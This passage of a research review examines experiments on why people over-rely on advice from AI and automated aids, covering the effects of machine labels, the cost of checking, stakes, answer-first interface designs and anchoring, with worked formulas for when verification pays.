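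Participants judged the comments but did not use them to make decisions, so this does not directly test whether people follow wrong advice. Humans had written all the comments with AI assistance, so the results were not affected by differences in writing style, which other experiments vary along with the label. Nahar and colleagues also cite an experiment by Gallegos and others (2026) in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Lower trust in AI does not always reduce its influence, even outside professional decisions.

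### What a label implies about accuracy

People may give more weight to a machine's advice because they expect algorithms to be better at the task, which would be ordinary inference rather than deference.

A small difference in expected accuracy is enough to produce the effects that Logg and colleagues found. Suppose someone's guesses about a stranger's weight are typically off by 20 pounds. If neither the person nor the adviser tends to guess too high or too low, and their errors are independent, the best weight to give the advice is:

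weight = (own error)² / ((own error)² + (adviser's error)²)

- another person, typically off by 20 pounds: 400 / (400 + 400) = 0.50
- an algorithm, typically off by 15 pounds: 400 / (400 + 225) = 0.64

A person who thinks the algorithm's errors are a quarter smaller should therefore give its advice 0.14 more weight. That is about the size of the label effects in Logg and colleagues' experiments, so this belief could explain them without any special respect for machines.

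People do hold such beliefs. In the air-traffic task, participants were much more confident in the algorithm's estimates than in human ones (3.76 compared with 2.69) before seeing either. But the researchers had described the algorithm as a sophisticated model built by thoughtful analysts, which gave participants a good reason to be confident. The students Dzindolet and colleagues tested also expected more of a computer than of a person. Such expectations are often justified. Bogert and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 136 studies in which algorithms were on average about 10% more accurate than human judgment.

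To isolate deference, an experiment therefore needs two advisers that people believe are equally accurate. Neither Logg and colleagues nor Bogert and colleagues gave accuracy figures in the experiments in the table above. Skitka's scenarios did include them, and people did not prefer the flight computer to equally reliable gauges. But gauges are machines too, so those scenarios could not show whether people prefer a machine to a person.

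Another of Logg and colleagues' experiments made the difference in accuracy explicit instead of removing it. They told 671 people that the advice was either the guess of one person picked at random from 314 or the output of an algorithm that used all 314 guesses. An ideal participant would give the single person a weight of 0.5 and the algorithm a weight close to 1. Participants actually gave the person 0.24 and the algorithm 0.34, a difference of only 0.10 when it should have been about 0.5. They may not have realised how accurate an average of 314 guesses is, but they did not give the algorithm too much weight.

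Researchers can also vary whether people learn the adviser's accuracy. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla use this design in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* to study managers who receive advice from an algorithm or a human. They expected that telling managers about a high but imperfect accuracy rate would increase reliance on the human. This might happen because people already assume an algorithm is accurate, so the figure is more surprising when it describes a person. If stating the same rate for both advisers eliminated the difference in reliance, that would suggest beliefs about accuracy had caused it.

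Even if two advisers are equally accurate overall, people could still think they are good at different cases. Someone might believe that a person and an algorithm count crowds equally well on average but that the algorithm is better with a packed stadium. It would then be reasonable to give the algorithm more weight on hard photographs, as Bogert and colleagues' participants did. To rule this out, the experiment would have to state how accurate each adviser is on the type of case that people are judging.

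### When the label makes no difference

If people follow wrong advice equally often from a machine and a colleague, they may be over-relying on advice in general, and "automation bias" would be a misleading name for what happened in the X-ray experiment. The effort, attention and anchoring accounts all predict that people will follow both sources equally often. Gaube and colleagues suggest that the diagnosis in the advice may have anchored the physicians and led them to look for features that confirmed it.

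Equal reliance on human and machine advice can also result from opposite effects that cancel out. A physician might rely more on an AI because they respect its ability more, but also rely more on a human colleague because they feel the colleague shares more of the blame for an error. To detect this, researchers would have to measure both beliefs, or vary one while keeping the other fixed.

Even if physicians have no special respect for computers, a general bias toward following advice could lead to more errors in hospitals when the advice comes from an AI than when it comes from a colleague. Gaube and colleagues point out that physicians usually look at a case themselves before asking a colleague, whereas an AI's answer can be on the screen from the start. Colleagues also discuss the case and say when they are unsure. An experiment that gives both advisers the same written text removes these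 differences, which is necessary to test the effect of the label but makes the human adviser less realistic.

### Replies open to the authority account

A defender of the authority account can say that people defer to machines only on tasks they think machines are good at. That would explain why people follow advice more when it is labelled as a machine's for counting a crowd, but not for medical advice or an argument about the news. Bogert and colleagues' finding about difficult photographs fits this explanation, although Logg and colleagues found no link between how hard people thought their task was and how much they relied on the advice. The explanation is useful only if researchers measure beforehand which tasks people think machines are good at. Otherwise, a defender could explain any negative result by saying that people must not have thought the machine was good at that task.

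Expertise may also matter. Logg and colleagues gave the same estimation and forecasting tasks to 301 people recruited online and 70 US national security professionals. The online participants gave more weight to advice from the algorithm than to advice from people. The professionals gave little weight to either, and were less accurate than the online participants when the advice was labelled as an algorithm's. The authority account might therefore describe laypeople better than experts, although it was meant to explain errors by pilots and radiologists. Even the less specialised physicians in the 2021 X-ray experiment did not clearly follow advice more when it was labelled as AI.

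Another possibility is that people used to defer to computers but no longer do. *Credibility and Computing Technology*, an article from the expert-system era, describes a long period when people held computers in high regard and films often portrayed them as infallible. The recent experiments on medical advice and fallacies suggest that the public is now more sceptical. Attitudes toward AI vary widely and help predict who misses its errors, so a change in the average attitude could plausibly change reliance.

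The existing experiments do not establish that attitudes towards machine advice have changed over time, because the older and newer ones used different tasks. Logg and colleagues describe a 2006 experiment by Promberger and Baron in which people imagining themselves as patients were more willing to accept an operation recommended by a doctor than one recommended by a computer. The experiments in which people favoured algorithms date from 2019 and 2021 and used estimation tasks. The advice was also labelled differently. When Logg and colleagues asked 226 people what an algorithm was, the most common answers described mathematics or a calculation, whereas someone who reads "written by AI" in 2026 may think of a chatbot. To show that attitudes have shifted, researchers would have to repeat one of the older experiments with the same task and label.

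## Whether the cost of checking and the stakes change reliance

If people copy an aid's wrong answers to save effort, they should copy fewer when checking is easier or mistakes have worse consequences. Researchers can vary both, but to tell whether people check too little, they also need to know how much checking would have been worthwhile.

### When a check pays

Suppose a bookkeeper uses a program that reads invoices and enters the amounts. Let r be the program's reliability (the share of entries it gets right), d the chance that a check catches an error, L the loss from an error that nobody catches, and c the cost of a check. If she never checks, her expected loss per entry is (1 − r) × L. If she always checks, she pays c each time and still suffers from the errors she overlooks, so her expected loss is c + (1 − r) × (1 − d) × L. Subtracting one from the other shows that checking pays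 if:

(1 − r) × d × L > c

Suppose the program is right 95% of the time, a check catches four in five errors, and an uncaught error takes 20 minutes to fix later. A check then saves an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × 20 = 0.8 minutes, so it is worth making if it takes less than 48 seconds. If the invoice is on the screen beside the entry, she should check. If she has to spend five minutes fetching it from a storeroom, she should skip the check unless an uncaught error would take more than about two hours to fix.

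The formula assumes that a check never does harm, but people sometimes "correct" an entry that was right. If the bookkeeper does this to 2% of the correct entries, and each mistake also loses her 20 minutes, the average loss is 0.95 × 0.02 × 20 = 0.38 minutes per check. A check is then worth only about 25 seconds.

Both the effort account and rational reliance predict that people check less as the cost of checking, c, rises, but they can differ on when people stop checking. A bookkeeper who is too reluctant to spend effort might skip every check that takes longer than 15 seconds. Only the skipped checks of between 15 and 48 seconds would count as bias, because under the formula, it is rational to skip longer ones.

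Raising the stakes can also help to tell the two apart. If L triples, a rational bookkeeper will make checks that take up to 144 seconds. One who accepts the program's entries out of habit will check no more than before, while one who gives too much weight to the effort of checking will check more, but still not enough. So people who don't check more when the stakes rise sharply are probably not relying on the aid rationally, but those who do may or may not be.

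The cost of checking, c, is hard to measure. Checking is tedious as well as slow, and if tedium counts as a cost, almost any failure to check can look rational. The formula is a real test only if researchers measure c separately from the behaviour they want to explain.

### Mazes with an unreliable guide

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports the most systematic experiments on the effort of checking. Earlier studies had found that people accept an AI's wrong answers just as often when it explains them as when it doesn't, unless the interface forces them to think first. Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected that checking the explanations in those studies took about as long as doing the task.

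In one experiment, people recruited online had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In some conditions it also highlighted a path to that exit, which went through a wall when the suggestion was wrong. Participants who saw the path could catch an error just by following it, while the others had to solve the maze themselves.

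In the first experiment, 340 people worked on mazes that were small (10 squares to a side), medium (25) or large (50). Without highlighting, people accepted far more wrong suggestions in medium mazes than in small ones. Highlighting made no clear difference in small or medium mazes, but it reduced overreliance in the large ones, where it saved the most work. Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected it to help in medium mazes too.

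The next experiment replaced the highlighted line with written directions ("left, up, right, up"), which people had to trace through the maze themselves. Overreliance was higher than with the line and no lower than with no explanation. This comparison is slightly weaker because the researchers recruited the group with written directions later and compared it with people from the first experiment.

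They then tried to make errors impossible to miss by turning the path blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion. With so few people, the true share who would accept at least one wrong suggestion could still be as high as about 20%. The blue line was also more like an alarm than an easy way to check, since it appeared only when the AI was wrong.

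In a fourth experiment, 114 people solved large mazes for one cent per correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the reward was 50 cents. If the reported estimates are in log-odds, as they appear to be, the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion were about 2.5 times as high at one cent as at 50 cents. They were about 12 times as high without the highlighted path as with it, so making the suggestions easier to check reduced over-reliance much more than raising the reward did.

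The formula makes this less surprising. Suppose a check catches 80% of errors. With an AI that is wrong a fifth of the time, a check is worth 0.2 × 0.8 × 50 = 8 cents at the higher rate and 0.16 cents at the lower one. The experiments normally paid $4 for 20 minutes, so participants earned 8 cents in about 24 seconds and 0.16 cents in about half a second. Following a line takes a few seconds, but solving a 50-by-50 maze may well take more than 24 seconds. So even for 50 cents, someone interested only in money might reasonably have accepted the AI's answer when there was no line to follow.

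But people did not care only about money. The first experiment paid no bonus, and the highlighted path still helped them reject wrong suggestions, so they must have cared about being right, or enjoyed the mazes, as some said they did. L is therefore larger than the bonus by an unknown amount.

The last experiment measured how much pay people would give up to save effort. It gave 76 people repeated choices between solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits and solving it with an explanation as well for fewer credits. The lower offer was adjusted until they had no clear preference. In medium mazes, people gave up about 19 more credits for an explanation that highlighted the path than for one that gave written directions. That is just under two cents, or five or six seconds' pay. The difference doesn't measure effort alone, because people earned credits only for correct answers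 and the highlighted path also made a correct answer more likely.

Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that overreliance is a strategic choice rather than an inevitable feature of human thinking. Their results show that overreliance can vary, but they recorded only people's answers, not whether people checked the advice. The explanations also changed two terms of the formula at once. Written directions take longer to follow than a line, which raises c, and it is easy to lose one's place in them, which lowers d. Some of the people who accepted a wrong exit may have traced the whole route and missed the wall. The researchers also did not compare how much anyone checked with how much checking would have been worthwhile, so a strategic choice could still be a poor one.

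### Complicated checks in medicine and elsewhere

Other tasks show a similar pattern, although less clearly. In *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) reviewed 40 studies of people working with automation, six of them in health care, and rated how complicated it was to verify the automation in each. They found automation bias even in people with a single task, typically when the task was diagnosis and verification was complicated. Researchers had usually thought that the bias appears only when people have several tasks to do at once.

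Competition from other tasks cannot explain those cases. But the review compared different studies, and those with complicated checks differed from the rest in many other ways. Diagnosis is also harder than monitoring, so participants may have made more errors of their own. A control group would have revealed this, but Lyell and Coiera note that few of the studies tested the bias against one.

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* varied task complexity and interruptions directly. Participants missed prescribing errors when the software gave no alert and acted on alerts that were wrong, but neither more complex tasks nor interruptions changed how often they did so. If people copy an aid to save effort, harder cases should have produced more copying, and if they copy because they are distracted, interruptions should have too. But a more complex case does not necessarily take longer to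 check. If the software has already named two drugs that might interact, looking them up may take the same time for a patient with two prescriptions as for one with six.

Checks can also be easy but useless. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people searched for information with a chatbot and had fact-checking tools available. Although 87% of them used a tool at least once, they still accepted some of the chatbot's errors. Some "verified" an answer by asking the same chatbot again. This takes almost no effort, but it is very unlikely to catch an error, because a chatbot that was wrong the first time is likely to repeat the error. These participants made some effort to check but overestimated how much the check could reveal.

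### When correcting the aid is extra work

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, ran a much larger experiment on effort, with 2,784 people recruited online in the United States. Each participant looked at ten tables from company reports. A figure for the company's greenhouse gas emissions, supposedly extracted by an AI, appeared above each table, and the participant had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves, imitating errors that language models had made on the same kind of table.

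The experiment varied three factors independently, which gave eight groups:

- Half the participants had to enter the right figure whenever they called the AI's figure wrong. The others only had to call it wrong.
- For half, the AI's first three figures were all correct, and for half they were all wrong.
- Half could win a bonus of £0.75 if they were among the most accurate 10%.

The results come from the last seven tables, where four of the AI's figures were wrong and three were right.

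People who had to enter the right figure accepted more of the AI's errors but rejected fewer of its correct figures. Overall, they were right 68% of the time, compared with 66% for people who did not have to enter anything, and a fuller statistical model showed no difference in accuracy.

The extra acceptance of errors fits the effort account, because calling a figure correct was now the quickest way to the next table. But the requirement added effort to correcting the AI, not to checking it, since participants had to read the table in either case to know whether the figure was right. If k is the effort of entering a correction, finding an error brings a benefit of only L − k, and checking is worthwhile if (1 − r) × d × (L − k) > c. Making corrections laborious can therefore discourage people from looking for errors, but it can also lead people who have found an error to keep quiet about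 it, even though the AI has not misled them. The experiment recorded only the final verdict, which is the same in both cases.

Having to enter a figure may also have made some people more careful. A participant who suspects an error and has to find the right number may find that the AI's figure was correct. That would explain why participants rejected fewer correct figures, but saving effort explains it too.

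The bonus had no consistent effect. It was worth an average of 7.5 pence per participant, roughly half a minute's pay for a task that took about nine minutes, excluding the instructions. A rational person would hardly have changed their behaviour for that, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of larger stakes. Beck and colleagues suggest that the participants may already have been doing their best.

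Their data on the types of error support this. Participants caught 82% of the figures with a wrong digit and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of the errors that required understanding the accounting rules. More effort would not have helped people who read the rules and still did not understand them. In such cases d is low however long the check takes, and people accept the error because they lack the knowledge to recognize it.

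Whether the AI's first three figures were right or wrong also made no difference. This seems to conflict with the results from Manzey's simulator, where students who had seen the aid fail were less likely to follow it later. But those students had an alarm that stayed on after a wrong repair. A participant who accepted three wrong emission figures may have had no reason to think less of the AI.

Attitude to AI and automation was the strongest predictor of performance. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had completed a survey on this. Those with a favourable view missed more of the AI's errors and were less accurate, although the sceptics rejected more correct figures.

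Beck and colleagues measured these attitudes but did not manipulate them, so it is unclear whether scepticism made people catch errors. People who know more about how AI goes wrong may be both more sceptical and better at spotting its mistakes. The sceptics also had an advantage because most of the AI's figures were wrong. Suppose a sceptic catches 80% of errors and wrongly rejects 20% of correct figures, while an enthusiast catches 60% and wrongly rejects 10%. The sceptic is then right 80% of the time, however accurate the AI is. The enthusiast is right 73% of the time when four of seven figures are wrong, but about 89% of the time when the AI is right 95% of the time.

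There was also no group that worked without suggestions, which Beck and colleagues regret.

### Reasoning problems and a rigged chatbot

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) did include such a baseline. Across three experiments, 1,372 participants in total answered seven short problems with tempting wrong answers. For example, a notebook and a pen cost £2.20 together, and the notebook costs £2 more than the pen. Most people first think the pen costs 20 pence, but it costs 10.

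Participants could consult a chatbot displayed beside each problem as much or as little as they liked. For each problem, hidden instructions randomly made the chatbot give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. In the first experiment, 121 people worked without the chatbot and 238 with it. The table shows how often participants answered correctly in this experiment and in the third, which added incentives and feedback.

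| Group | No AI | Correct AI available | Faulty AI available |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, control | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, incentives and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

In the first experiment, people consulted the chatbot on slightly more than half of the problems. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they gave its answer 79.8% of the time. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of using their own intuition or reasoning. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which people hand over part of a task but keep thinking about it, as when they use a calculator.

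The 79.8% figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answer was the one people tend to think of anyway. People without AI were wrong on 54% of the problems. The faulty chatbot lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points overall. If it affected only the 53% of problems on which people consulted it, accuracy on those fell by about 27 points. So without the chatbot, people would have correctly answered roughly a third of the problems on which they gave its wrong answer.

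Consulting the chatbot was also not clearly a mistake. Although it was wrong half the time, it raised average accuracy from 46% without AI to about 51%, because many people fail these problems on their own. Participants did not know that the researchers had rigged it, and someone used to chatbots that are nearly always right on short puzzles would have seen little reason to check. No money depended on the answers either. Shaw and Nave accept that cognitive surrender can be sensible when the system is better than the person.

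Shaw and Nave also infer surrender from people's answers, not from a record of how carefully they checked. Across the three experiments, when people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they gave its answer in 73.2% of cases, which Shaw and Nave counted as surrender. In 19.7%, they rejected its answer and gave the correct one, which counted as offloading. In the remaining 7.1%, they rejected its answer but were still wrong. Someone who worked through the chatbot's explanation carefully but missed the flaw would therefore count as having surrendered. In Manzey's simulator, too, answers were a poor guide to how much people had checked.

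The second experiment tested time pressure. About half of the 485 participants had 30 seconds for each problem, and the others had no time limit. The limit reduced accuracy without AI from 46.9% to 32.6%. But when participants consulted the faulty chatbot, they followed its wrong answers no more often with the limit (72.3% of the time) than without it (74.6%).

That result may still fit the effort account. The account predicts more reliance under time pressure because thinking a problem through takes up more of the available time, but asking a chatbot takes time too, and Shaw and Nave counted an unanswered problem as wrong. The pathologists who gave an AI's estimate more weight under a ten-second countdown could see the estimate from the start. Time pressure may increase copying only when copying is faster than the alternatives.

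In the third experiment, 238 of 450 participants earned $0.20 and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each correct answer. They also learned after every problem whether they had been right. When they consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they rejected its answer 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the control group.

The experiment cannot show whether the money or the feedback did this. Under the formula, both make checking more worthwhile. The money raises L, and the feedback lowers people's estimate of r by showing them that the chatbot is often wrong. Someone who starts out thinking that the chatbot is 95% reliable and learns that it is 50% reliable should value a check ten times as much, because 1 − r has risen from 0.05 to 0.5. The feedback could therefore have had the larger effect. People became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more distrustful of the chatbot,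 since they also followed its correct answers slightly more often, 92.2% of the time compared with 87.6%. Separating the two effects would have required one group with only the money and another with only the feedback.

The combination may not have made people less dependent on the chatbot. It raised accuracy by 22 points on the problem that each participant solved without AI, so it made people better at the problems in general. The faulty chatbot lowered their accuracy by about 19 points from that higher baseline, whereas it lowered the control group's by about 12. The difference between these two drops could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the combination reduced the harm.

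### Raising the stakes alone

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested stakes more cleanly in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. They asked participants about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, because the language model they used nearly always got these wrong. Participants could decline to answer. In three of the five experiments, some participants gained $0.10 for each right answer and lost $0.10 for each wrong one, while others had nothing at stake.

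With money at stake, people asked the AI for advice on an average of 4.93 of the six questions, compared with 5.44 without it, and their accuracy rose from 10% to 17%. In the next experiment, which reminded them of the stakes before every question, they asked 4.53 times instead of 5.27, and accuracy rose from 11% to 16%. People without AI in that experiment got 27% or 28% right whether or not money was at stake. So the money did not improve people's memory for films, and must have helped people with AI by making them rely on it less.

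But most of the reliance remained. With reminders and money at stake, people with AI declined only 8% of the questions and lost about six cents per question on average, though they would have lost nothing by declining them all.

Laziness does not explain this well, because declining took no more effort than answering. When gains and losses are equal in size, answering is the better choice if the answer is more likely right than wrong. In the experiment that asked about confidence, people with AI and money at stake rated their confidence at 73.5 out of 100, compared with 37.7 for people without AI. If they believed those ratings, they were right to answer. Their mistake was to assume that a model's answer about a minor detail in a film is probably correct. The researchers designed the experiment to make that assumption false and did not warn the participants.

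*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) collected language-model users' descriptions of what they do, and a quarter said that whether they verify an answer depends on the expected consequences of an error. One user came close to describing the formula, reporting that they verify more when an error would matter more and when the answer seems illogical. Many deliberately left trivial facts unchecked. These self-reports show that people are familiar with the idea of weighing stakes, but not that they weigh them correctly. In most cases, people seemed to skip verification because they lacked the knowledge to do it.

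### How much of the bias effort explains

Of all the factors in these experiments, the effort of checking has the best-supported effect on reliance. People accept far fewer wrong answers when they can check by following a line instead of solving a large maze, and this can happen without any change in their beliefs about machines. The authority account doesn't readily explain that result, but the attention account does, because a bright line also draws the eye to the place where the AI went wrong. An experiment could separate effort from attention by keeping the line equally visible but making people wait, or click repeatedly, before it appeared.

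Money has a smaller effect, which is harder to interpret because the sums were between one cent and 50 cents an answer. Someone who ignores 7.5 pence may still check carefully when a patient's life depends on it, and none of these experiments had stakes of that kind. However, the pilots and radiologists who followed faulty aids in earlier studies knew how serious such errors would be in their real work, although the simulated flights and test images put nobody at risk.

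Some errors would remain even if checking took no effort and the stakes were high. The students in Manzey's simulator who opened every reading had already done most of the work of checking. The participants who could not apply the accounting rules would have gained little from trying harder, and those who asked about films had misjudged the AI's reliability. Saving effort is therefore a major cause of overreliance when checking is possible but laborious, and a minor one when people can't recognise the error or don't suspect it.

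It is still unknown whether saving effort in this way is a bias, because no experiment here measured all four terms of the formula. An experiment with the mazes could do so. Researchers would tell participants how often the AI is right, pay them a fixed sum for each correct exit, and record whether participants trace the path before answering. To measure d, they would instruct participants to check a set of suggestions. To measure c, they would find the lowest payment for which the same participants will do a check. Participants who then skipped checks worth more to them than that payment would be relying on the AI too much by their own standards.

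## Whether answering before seeing the advice removes the bias

The effort and anchoring accounts both predict that people will copy fewer of an aid's errors if they answer before seeing its advice. The effort account predicts this because they have already done the work, and the anchoring account because they start from their own answer. Answering first is one form of cognitive forcing, in which an interface makes people think before they can use the aid's answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues interpret such designs as changing how much effort people can save by copying. But people could also copy fewer errors because they start from their own answer.

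### Answering first, waiting or asking

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people recruited online to make meals healthier. Each participant saw a photograph of a meal, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate from a list of about ten, and chose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it recognised and suggested what to swap. On a quarter of the meals, it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate, so it suggested replacing an ingredient with little carbohydrate.

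Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation at once. Others had one of three forcing designs: they answered alone and could then revise, waited 30 seconds while a message said that the AI was processing the image, or saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button. The table shows what each design changes.

| Design | Thinking before the advice | Time before the advice | Starting point | Commitment to own answer |
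|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion at once | Optional | None | The AI's answer | No |
| Answer first | Needed, unless the person guesses | As long as the person takes | Own answer | Yes |
| Forced wait | Optional | 30 seconds | The AI's answer, unless the person thinks while waiting | No |
| Suggestion on request | Optional | As long as the person likes | The AI's answer, unless the person thinks before clicking | No |

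Someone who spends the 30-second wait looking at their phone thinks no more about the question than they would have without the wait, and the AI's answer is still the first one they see. Under the effort account, the wait should help a little, because accepting the suggestion then saves only mental effort, not time. Under the attention account, it should also help somewhat, because the meal is the main thing on the screen during the wait. Under the anchoring account, it helps only people who settle on an answer before the suggestion appears. If people defer to the AI, the wait should do nothing, and the message about processing might even make the suggestion seem more thorough.

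The button should do little for people who want to save effort, because they can click it immediately. Answering first should work best if either the effort or the anchoring account is right. It should also help under the responsibility account if people feel they have to defend the answer they entered.

| | No AI | Suggestion at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the main source of carbohydrate, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
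| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong suggestion | – | 64% | 48% |
| Rated the system as complex (1–5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

Forcing reduced overreliance from 64% to 48%, but people were still right far less often than those who had no AI. Forcing also did not make people more accurate overall. Since the AI was right on three-quarters of the meals, the averages imply that accuracy on those meals fell from roughly 72% to 67%, which offset most of the gain on the other meals.

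Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between the three forcing designs. But fewer than 50 people saw each design, and each person received only three wrong suggestions in it, so the experiment could easily have missed a real advantage for answering first.

The result for answering first is still hard to explain by effort or anchoring alone, because people had already done the work and started from their own answer. Working without help, people found the right ingredient on 49% of the meals that the AI got wrong. If the answer-first group began at about that level and ended near the forcing average of 27%, nearly half of those who had been right must have switched to a wrong answer. They may have deferred to the AI, or correctly reasoned that it was better at the task than they were. Copying every suggestion would have found the right ingredient 75% of the time.

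### Who benefits, and who minds

Buçinca and colleagues describe a trade-off in which people least like the designs that most reduce over-reliance. The evidence is mixed. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, but their ratings of trust and of wanting to use the system were only slightly lower, and chance could explain those differences. The main support is a correlation in which people who trusted and liked their system less did better when the AI was wrong. But people may have liked the system less because they caught the AI's errors.

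The researchers also measured need for cognition, a liking for effortful thought, and split the participants at the median.

| | Suggestion at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|
| High need for cognition: followed the wrong suggestion | 77% | 57% |
| High need for cognition: found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 8% | 29% |
| Low need for cognition: followed the wrong suggestion | 50% | 37% |
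| Low need for cognition: found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 9% | 26% |

Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing mostly helps people who enjoy thinking. Overreliance fell significantly only in that half of the participants, and only that half improved significantly on the full answer, which included the replacement. But a significant result in only one half is weak evidence that the halves differ, and both halves got much better at finding the right ingredient.

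In the table, people who like thinking followed the wrong suggestion more often than people who don't when it appeared at once. This is a bigger puzzle for the effort account, because the reverse should be true if people copy to avoid thinking. One possible reason is that people who don't like thinking made many more errors of their own, 38% compared with 16%, so they may have paid less attention to both the meal and the AI. People who like thinking also trusted and liked the forcing designs less. The others rated both kinds of design about the same, which is odd if people dislike forcing because it is hard work.

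### Advice before or after one's own judgment

Other experiments changed only the order in which people answered and saw the advice. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) describes one by Green and Chen, in which people estimated how likely defendants were to miss their court date or be arrested before trial. Those who gave an estimate, saw an algorithm's figure and then revised their estimate were more accurate than those who saw the figure first or not at all. However, they also judged each case twice, so the extra thought could have helped as much as starting from their own estimate.

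Agudo and colleagues based their experiments on RisCanvi, a system that rates the risk that prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials see its rating and then confirm or change it, without first recording their own view, and they disagree with it only 3.2% of the time. In the first experiment, 150 people in Spain read seven testimonies about each of three defendants. A supposed AI rated the probability of guilt, correctly for the first two defendants and wrongly for the third. Half the participants confirmed or changed the rating and then gave their own judgment with the rating hidden, while the other half judged first. Across two experiments, wrong ratings reduced accuracy, particularly when they came before the person's own judgment.

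This shows that a wrong rating distorts the judgment that follows it. It is weaker evidence that judging first protects people from a later rating, because a judgment made before the rating appears can't be influenced by it. The relevant measure of protection is how often people who had already judged then confirmed the wrong rating. All the participants had also read the testimonies before either step, so the AI's rating was never the first thing they learned about the case.

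*Bias by Necessity* (2026) compares the two orders more directly. People saw a high or low number either before or after some background information, and then made an estimate. On average, their estimates lay 51% of the way from that number to the true value when the number came first, and 68% of the way when the background came first. (The reported effect size of 0.52 doesn't match the reported means and standard deviations, which give about 0.79.) The result fits anchoring, but it could also fit the attention account, because people who see the number first may read the background less carefully.

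Order matters in only one direction for summaries written by a language model. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 people four products from Amazon: a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags. Participants rated each product three times: after reading its description, after seeing either an AI summary of customer reviews or some of the reviews, and after seeing the other. The researchers rewrote some positive summaries to make them negative, so the summary and the reviews sometimes disagreed.

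The summaries changed people's opinions more when they came before the reviews, but the reviews had about the same influence in either position. If people simply held on to whatever they saw first, the reviews should also have had less influence when they came second. A more ordinary explanation is that a summary adds little once someone has read the reviews, while reviews still add detail to a summary. But when the two conflicted, the summary was not redundant, and people may have discounted it because they had just read evidence against it. Wang and colleagues also found that participants rated the reviews as more helpful, even when the summary had changed their opinions more.

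### More time to adjust

If people start from the AI's answer and stop adjusting too early, more time should let them adjust further. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Deciding Fast and Slow* with 47 people who predicted whether students would pass or fail a course. After 15 practice cases, each participant judged 36 students with an AI's prediction always on the screen. They had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student and could not move on early. The researchers had reversed the AI's correct prediction for eight students whom participants should have been able to judge for themselves.

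Participants disagreed with the reversed predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% of the time when they had 25. They disagreed with the predictions for the other students about 10% of the time under either limit. So extra time helped people reject bad advice without making them disagree more in general.

Rastogi and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, and describe the bias with a formula. In simplified form:

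odds of a pass = (odds from the student's record) × (odds from the AI's prediction)^β

If β is 1, the person gives the AI's prediction the weight it deserves. If β is more than 1, they give it too much. Suppose a student's record makes a pass six times as likely as a fail, but an AI that is right 80% of the time predicts a fail:

- β = 1: 6 × (0.2 / 0.8) = 1.5, so the person predicts a pass
- β = 2: 6 × (0.2 / 0.8)² ≈ 0.38, so the person predicts a fail

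However, someone with β = 1 who thinks the AI is right 94% of the time gets 6 × (0.06 / 0.94) ≈ 0.38 and also predicts a fail. How often people agree with an AI therefore can't show whether they are anchored to it or just think it is very accurate. Participants here had good reason to think it was very accurate, because the researchers told them it was right 85% of the time and chose practice cases consistent with that figure. In the main task, only 58% of its predictions were right.

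A larger experiment with 479 people allowed the extra time only when the AI was unsure. Participants could see three facts about each student that the AI lacked, such as hours of study, so they had something to add. The table shows how often people were right when the AI was both wrong and unsure.

| Group | Time per student in these cases | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 25 seconds | 61.8% |
| AI, same time for every student | About 18 seconds | 36.4% |
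| AI, time assigned at random | 10 or 25 seconds | 36.2% |
| AI, more time when it was unsure | 25 seconds | 37.5% |
| AI, more time and a label saying its confidence was low | 25 seconds | 43.8% |

Given the same 25 seconds, people who saw a wrong prediction did 24 points worse than people who saw none. Extra time alone made almost no difference, although the first experiment suggests that seven more seconds should have improved performance by about seven points. The label seems to have helped, but no group had the label without the extra time, so the experiment can't show whether both were necessary. An effect of the label would suggest that people consider how reliable the AI is, which pure anchoring would not require.

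Even a clear effect of time would not show whether the bias comes from anchoring or from saving effort, because anchoring may itself be a way of saving effort. Rastogi and colleagues draw on a theory by Lieder and others in which people adjust away from an anchor until further adjustment is no longer worth the time.

### Distant advice and worthless numbers

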